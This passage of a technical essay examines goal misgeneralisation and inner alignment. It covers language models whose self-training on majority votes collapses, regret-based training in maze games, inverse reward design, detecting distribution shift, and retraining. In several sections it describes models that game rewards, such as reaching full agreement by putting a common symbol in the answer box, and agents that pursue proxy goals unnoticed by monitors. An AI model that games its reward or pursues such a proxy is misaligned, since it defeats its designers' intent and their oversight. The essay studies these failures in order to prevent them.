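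This model could still solve the problem but used its final answer to get agreement. That resembles goal misgeneralisation, except that the feedback was faulty from the start because the engineers had specified agreement as the reward. The model found the most reliable way to produce it. The example supports the claim that adapting towards a correlate can undo correct behaviour without removing the underlying ability, but it does not show that a model trained with a correct reward would adopt such a correlate by itself.

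The update rule can make a collapse of this kind hard to reverse. The version of GRPO that many of these studies use divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. If a share $v$ of the answers agree with the majority, the scores after this division are

$$A_{\text{majority}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}},\qquad A_{\text{minority}}=-\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}.$$

When half the answers agree, these are 1 and −1. When 90% agree, they are 0.33 and −3, and at 99% they are 0.10 and about −10. A rare dissenting answer is thus penalized heavily, even if it is the only correct one. *JURY-RL* (2026) attributes the suppression of exploration by votes to this penalty, and points out that a model can reach full agreement by putting a common symbol in the answer box.

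Gupta and Joshi collect several measurements of the decline. In one of He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps. In a run from another study, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The training reward rose during both runs, so an engineer watching only the reward would have thought they were going well. Even the most stable settings in He and colleagues' study collapsed by roughly step 1,000.

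A model can also lose the ability to solve some problems without a drop in its average accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models trained by majority vote lost 21.6% of the problems and gained only 0.7%, although the success rate of a single answer stayed level or improved. A model can stop solving a problem that it used to solve one time in five and offset the loss by becoming more consistent on problems that it already solved most of the time.

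These failures come mostly from long runs on large collections of questions. TTRL adapts to a small set, and He and colleagues found that training on small, specialised datasets did not cause collapse, even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong. They therefore consider test-time training a fairly safe use of self-made rewards. But a model can avoid collapse and still become surer of a wrong answer.

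### Why more votes are not enough

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the same pattern as He and colleagues. Early results are comparable to those from training on true answers, but performance may later collapse. The paper proposes stopping training early, which requires knowing when accuracy has begun to fall. *Co-rewarding* (2025) makes training more stable by basing the reward on a second view of the problem, such as a reworded question, so that the model can't earn it just by agreeing with itself on one wording. The model would still be rewarded for a wrong answer if the same misconception affected its answers to both versions.

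Taking more samples removes only part of the error. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the chance error in a small sample from a bias in the majority answer that would remain with unlimited samples. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. The wrong answer wins the vote 68% of the time with 5 samples and about 95% of the time with 65. If the percentages were reversed, the right answer would win equally often, and the votes would look the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. Their method makes the model learn more cautiously from uncertain votes, which addresses only the chance error.

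A little outside information can help a lot. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, true answers for 20% of the questions prevented collapse when the researchers chose the questions carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another, researchers used a software tool to weight the votes. Only 25% to 39% of the answers it approved were correct, but weighted voting still beat plain voting on all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding every answer the tool rejected made the results worse.

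*JURY-RL* uses a stricter check. The model proposes an answer by vote, and Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, determines whether that answer is rewarded. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine tests, compared with 35.56 for training on true answers. The method works only for questions that a person or another program can translate into formal mathematics. Lean checks only the translated statement, so a correct proof of a mistranslated problem would still earn the reward.

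## The argument for the risk, and what would weaken each premise

Few tasks outside mathematics have a checker as strict as Lean. For an agent that must adapt without one, the case for expecting trouble rests on four premises:

1. An agent that adapts well without reward relies on a stand-in for reward that it learned in training.
2. Training leaves open which stand-in it learns.
3. Deployment will include cases in which the stand-in and the reward disagree.
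4. In those cases the agent stays competent, and no signal corrects it.

If all four premises are true, the agent will competently pursue the wrong thing and keep doing so. Most of this argument comes from *What is inner alignment?*, although Leike does not set it out as a list. A remedy only has to make one premise false, but several of the remedies depend on a trustworthy reward in the cases where the stand-in fails.

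### When only the dynamics change

An agent that receives no reward at test time can learn what counts as success only from training. So premise 1 is true, in a broad sense, of every such agent, and how much it matters depends on what the agent uses in place of reward.

If the goal is the same in every task and only the dynamics differ, the premise can be true but harmless. NoRML's point agent sees its own position, and its progress towards $(1,0)$ always coincides with reward as long as the goal stays there.

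In a task like that, however, the designers could have supplied the reward, because they know where the goal is and can calculate its distance from the agent's position with a line of code. The problem is harder when the agent's observations don't determine its reward, as with the half-cheetah, which can't observe how far it has run.

Keeping the goal fixed is not enough to prevent the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three maze games. Each game kept one reward function throughout and varied only the layout, yet many of the agents learned to pursue something else, such as the corner where the cheese usually lay. These agents saw the whole maze and did not adapt at test time, so the error was already in the trained policy. If an agent with the same policy could also adapt to a damaged leg,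 it would presumably still go to the corner.

The direct remedy is to let the agent observe more of what determines its reward. A robot chef with a cheap moisture sensor would not need a correlate of water damage, though it would still need one of scratched counters.

### Training on cases where the correlate fails

Designers can narrow down what an agent learns as a stand-in for reward by training it on cases in which the correlates conflict, as in the two-armed bandit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the number of such cases an agent needs depends on the training objective.

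A level, $\theta$, is a particular maze, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that level under the true goal $R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one, so training there can never discourage a policy that is optimal for the proxy. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than $C$. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

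Ordinary training maximises the average return over levels from a fixed distribution. In practice it stops at a policy whose average return is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, then at least one of these nearly optimal policies pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than $\beta C$ of the true return in deployment. A policy that pursues the proxy in every level loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others. Its average training loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, so it is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

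For example, suppose 1% of training mazes have cheese away from the corner. An agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 in training. If 90% of deployment mazes are distinguishing with $C=0.5$, the same agent can lose more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy can pass training, but whether training produces it depends on the network and the optimiser.

The alternative objective uses regret, the shortfall from the best possible return in the same level:

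$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Minimax expected regret asks for the policy whose worst case is smallest,

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G^R(\pi;\theta)\big],$$

where an adversary may choose any distribution $\Lambda$ over the levels. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep presenting mazes with the cheese far from the corner until the agent stops ignoring it. A rare level therefore counts as much as a common one.

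Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return in deployment, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy with worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$ therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels. The designers don't need to know in advance what the proxy is, but they do need to be able to train in the distinguishing levels and have a reliable reward there.

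An adversary that minimised the agent's return would be less useful than one that maximised its regret, because it could choose mazes that nobody can solve. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, so a regret-maximising adversary discards it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a return-minimising adversary in the cheese-in-the-corner game, unsolvable mazes filled about 80% of the adversary's store for most training mixtures, and the agents did not learn to perform well even in ordinary mazes.

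### What minimax regret achieved in the mazes

All three games use a 13-by-13 grid. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of training levels that distinguished the two goals, then tested the agents on levels that nearly all did. The last column gives the approximate share needed for ordinary training to produce the intended behaviour.

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share that ordinary training needed |
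|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The researchers approximated the adversary in two ways. The simpler algorithm stores levels on which the agent's estimated regret was high and trains the agent on them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small edits to the stored levels, so one distinguishing maze can become many. In the corner game, every regret-based version generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did with fewer. With exact regret values, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000.

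Exact regret can rarely be calculated, because that requires knowing the best possible return, though a graph algorithm could calculate that return in these mazes. The practical estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. This estimate failed in the keys-and-chests game, where ACCEL using it did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels in that game have many keys and few chests, so an agent seldom gets a high return by chance, and its estimated regret is small.

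The methods also failed when the training levels included no distinguishing levels, unless ACCEL could create some through its edits. Even fairly robust agents did poorly at some cheese positions when the researchers tested 122 of them in the same maze. In the dish game, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still did less to prevent misgeneralisation at the lowest shares than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

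The choice of inputs also mattered. In the dish game, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When each position was encoded once, all the methods, including ordinary training, were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. This result and Brown and Young's success in predicting preferences from training history weaken premise 2. They suggest that designers can influence and partly predict which stand-in the agent learns, even if training doesn't determine it in principle.

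### When the agent can't see which task it faces

Minimax regret has a weaker guarantee in reward-free meta-RL, where the agent usually can't observe the task directly. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the agent pulls once. A lamp marks the rewarding arm in 90% of tasks, and nothing else tells the arms apart. Ordinary training on this mixture produces an agent that follows the lamp and gets an average reward of 0.9.

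An adversary may choose only tasks where the lamp is wrong, or only tasks where it is right. If the agent follows the lamp with probability $p$, its regret is $1-p$ when the lamp is right and $p$ when it is wrong. The worst-case regret is smallest at $p=1/2$, so the minimax agent ignores the lamp and earns 0.5.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a modified guarantee for such cases. The agent's return is within $\varepsilon+g$ of the best available, where $g$ is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the smallest achievable regret on the deployment tasks. Here $g=0.5-0.1=0.4$, which is what the minimax agent gives up. They mention a refined rule that could strengthen the guarantee by also ranking the policies that tie on worst-case regret. It would not help with the lamp, because only $p=1/2$ achieves the smallest worst-case regret.

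Separating cases therefore help a reward-free agent only if it can observe something else that tracks reward when the usual correlate fails. The agent in the mazes had this evidence because it could always see the cheese. Without such evidence, training against the worst case can teach an agent to ignore a signal that is usually right.

### Feedback from a language model

An earlier method used a language model both to find the separating cases and to judge them. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used the maze in which a mouse learns to go to the upper right corner instead of to the cheese. They trained an agent for two-thirds of the planned 75 million steps, then showed 300 of its runs to GPT-4 Turbo and asked how the agent's goal might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, the response stated that the cheese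 and its location were indistinguishable in the training mazes.

The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of runs. They fitted a reward model to GPT-4's preferences and used that model in place of the original reward for the rest of training. This training took place in the original mazes, because they assumed that nobody could measure the true reward in the new ones. The setting thus resembles reward-free deployment, except that the outer loop was still running.

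They varied the size of the region around the corner in which the cheese could appear during training. The method improved generalisation for seven of the sizes and matched the ordinary reward for three. The gain was largest at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, because the cheese was always in the corner, so no reward model could separate going to the cheese from going to the corner in those mazes.

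GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes, but it judged correctly in 77% of cases whether a path reached the cheese. Half of the paths in that test did, so guessing would have scored 50%. Newer models would probably give more accurate labels, but that would not help at size 1, where no maze separated the two goals.

### Keeping several candidate rewards

If training cannot determine what the reward is, an agent could consider several possible rewards and avoid actions that score badly under some of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for a different problem, in which the designers have written a faulty reward function. The robot treats the written function as evidence of what the designers want, and interprets that evidence in light of the environment they had in mind.

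Let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a path $\xi$, such as the number of steps on grass. The written reward weights these features by $\tilde w$ and the intended reward by $w^*$. The method assumes that the designers were likely to choose weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid\tilde w\big]\Big).$$

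The expectation is over the paths that a robot optimising $\tilde w$ would take in the training environment, and $\beta$ here measures how good the designers are at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate $w^*$. If the training environment contained no lava, candidates that penalise lava and candidates that ignore lava fit the evidence equally well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit that the inference requires knowing which rewards the designers could have written and how the robot turns a reward into behaviour.

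The robot draws a sample of candidates and plans for the worst of them at each step:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\sum_{s_t\in\xi}\min_{w}\,w^\top\phi(s_t).$$

In one test, two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of terrain in training. In deployment, one sensor's reading for lava matched the target and the other's matched grass. A robot that followed the written reward exactly could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. In a harder version, the cautious robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each cell, but it still entered lava less often than the robot that followed the written reward. The method worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every cell into one of the known terrain types, because the classifier could misclassify lava as the target.

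The sensors pose the same problem as the two numbers in the two-armed bandit, where caution led to the worse arm. Unlike the bandit agent, the robot had a familiar option. Suppose the bandit had a third arm returning $(0.5,\,0.5)$. Its worst-case score is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B, so a cautious agent would choose it. The agent would earn 0.5 per pull, more than the 0.3 from B but less than the 0.8 from A.

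Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, since the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary. One option is to give the starting state the same value under every candidate, which encourages the robot to stay put when it is very unsure. In the tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, using the average features of the training environment as the reference point worked better, probably because the test maps were similar. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes another way to be cautious, which is to favor actions whose reward varies little among the candidates.

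A cautious robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one, and the published version covers only rewards that are weighted sums of features. It assumes that designers' mistakes are random, but people often make the same mistake repeatedly.

A reward-free network has no list of candidate rewards, but researchers could train several copies of NoRML's learned function from different random seeds and have the agent act only where they agree. However, different seeds do not guarantee that the copies learn different stand-ins for reward. Most of the agents that Brown and Young trained favoured shape over colour, and a group of such agents could all agree and still be wrong. Designers would have to make the copies differ deliberately, for instance by encouraging some to rely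 on colour.

### Detecting that the tasks have changed

Whether deployment includes cases in which the stand-in fails depends on where people use the agent. NoRML's tests included no such cases, because the test tasks came from the same range as the training tasks. Designers can try to avoid such cases by limiting an agent to the buildings or customers it was trained for.

A widely used agent is almost certain to fail sometimes. If the stand-in fails in one task in a thousand, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over 1,000 tasks and over 99.99% over 10,000. At that rate the average loss may still be tiny, so the premise matters mainly where a single failure would do serious harm or where the rate could rise.

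Leike's remedy, described below, requires people to detect when the tasks change, so that they know whether they can still trust the agent and the reward function. A detector can look for unfamiliar inputs, but in the two-armed bandit the values 0.8 and 0.1 are each familiar. Only a detector that had learned that the two numbers always match would flag the pair. The agent would then still need someone to consult. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite 2024 work by Trinh and others in which an agent that recognises an unfamiliar situation can ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking.

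False alarms could take up much of the expert's time. Suppose that 20% of tasks contain something new but harmless, such as different wallpaper, and another 1% contain a broken correlate. A detector that flags every novelty sends 21% of tasks to the expert, and only one in 21 of those needs attention. Inverse reward design is more selective, because it flags a task only when the candidate rewards disagree about an action. It would not flag different wallpaper if none of the candidate rewards depended on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim that their system detects and avoids distribution shift in this way. However, it can detect only disagreements among the candidate rewards it includes.

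Detection is harder when the agent causes the shift, because the change can be gradual. Suppose an agent drives away 1% of its remaining original users each week. A monitor that compares each week with the previous one and sounds an alarm at a 5% change will never sound it, although about 41% of the original users are gone after a year. If it compared each week with the training population instead, it would sound the alarm in the sixth week. Even then, it might miss the cause if it relied on satisfaction surveys, since users who have left don't answer them.

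### Whether the agent stays competent

Premise 4 contains two claims, and the evidence for continued competence is mixed. In the three maze games, agents that failed at the true goal scored well on the proxy goal, so they had kept their skills. Brown and Young's agents made largely consistent choices among objects they had never seen. But some changes also damage skill. Najarro and Risi's robot covered less than half its usual distance with a new leg injury, and DeepMind's imitating agent got stuck when researchers flipped its view. The premise holds for changes that separate the correlate from reward but leave the skill intact.

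An inner loop could make such cases more common, because it is meant to recover an agent's skill in unfamiliar conditions. For example, relearning to walk after an injury does not teach a robot where it should go. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat a related warning from earlier work that making an agent's skills more robust without correcting its goal could make the results worse.

The other claim, that no signal corrects the agent, is true by construction of the agent's own learning, but people may still notice its errors. A customer who gets the wrong dinner will complain, and the manufacturer can act on complaints. The amount of damage done before then depends on how visible the error is. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of language-model agents, notes that over a long task a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone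 detects it.

Checking each step may not solve the problem, because an agent heading for the wrong corner of a maze may make no mistake at any single turn. The same review discusses process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that they detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

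### Leike's proposal to retrain

In *What is inner alignment?*, Leike proposes restarting the outer loop to retrain the agent on the new tasks. If designers have a reward function that they trust on those tasks, the retraining will correct the stand-in. He says this reduces the inner problem to problems that researchers must solve anyway for "outer" alignment, which concerns whether the reward function captures what people want. The method needs a reliable way to evaluate the agent's behaviour and a way to detect that the tasks have changed. In high-stakes settings, the agent must also explore safely until the retraining is complete.

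The lack of reward at test time limits retraining but does not rule it out when reward is only expensive to measure. The manufacturer of the robot chef cannot fit sensors in every home, but it could fit them in twenty of the new kitchens and retrain the robot there. The robot would still adapt without reward in the other kitchens.

The amount of scored experience could be large. In the dish game, distinguishing levels had to make up about 1% of the 200 million steps of ordinary training, or about two million. A robot taking one step per second would need about 23 days of continuous operation to collect them. Retraining might need far less because it starts from a competent agent, but these experiments trained agents from scratch. Regret-based selection could reduce the amount further if the designers can estimate regret well enough.

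The objection is much stronger when nobody can reliably evaluate the new behaviour. Retraining then depends on the unsolved problem of how to evaluate it, and Leike's reduction shows only that a solution to that problem would help here too. Designers might be tempted to use a convenient substitute for the trusted reward. If the substitute is only a correlate of that reward, training on it can make the model worse, as happened with language models trained on their own majority votes.

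Retraining may also come too late. Leike warns that designers who use a reward model based on human feedback must update it quickly enough, and that the agent may cause a shift faster than they can do so. He cites Atari experiments in which agents overfitted to a reward model that was updated too slowly. Retraining would then make the agent better at maximizing reward from an outdated model.

The harm from delay grows quickly if the agent's own behaviour increases the shift. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and its stand-in fails in 2% of them. If the failure rate stays constant, there are 280 failures in two weeks and 560 in four. If the agent's behaviour doubles the rate every week, there are 420 and 2,100.

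Krueger and colleagues found that outer loops can favour agents that change their own inputs to improve their scores. A deployed agent is not under this pressure once its outer loop stops, but it could be if designers restart the loop and keep retraining the agent on live users. Retraining on a fixed sample of tasks could reduce the pressure, but the sample would become outdated.

Retraining also does not guarantee that the new stand-in for reward is the right one. It removes stand-ins that conflict with the reward on the new tasks, but several others may survive. Brown and Young's agents kept some of the values from their first stage of training after a second stage with a different goal. Retraining the robot in kitchens where an old stand-in is merely useless might leave it in place, and it could then mislead the robot elsewhere. Tasks in which following the old stand-in reduces reward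 would be more likely to remove it.

Finally, retraining may come too late. It can reduce later losses, but it can't undo a fire that the chef has already started. Leike's condition of safe exploration addresses this by requiring the agent to avoid unsafe states in the new tasks before its update. But the agent then has to recognise unsafe states in unfamiliar surroundings, and it may fail to if it relies on a stand-in that has stopped tracking reward.

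Cautious planning over several candidate rewards could cover part of this gap, because it keeps the agent away from states that are terrible under at least one candidate. But the agent then gathers little information about those states, so retraining would have to get it from elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training on a wide range of situations in simulators and learned models of the world. An agent can start fires in a simulated kitchen without causing real damage, and the outer loop can penalise each one, provided the simulation includes whatever makes the real kitchen dangerous.
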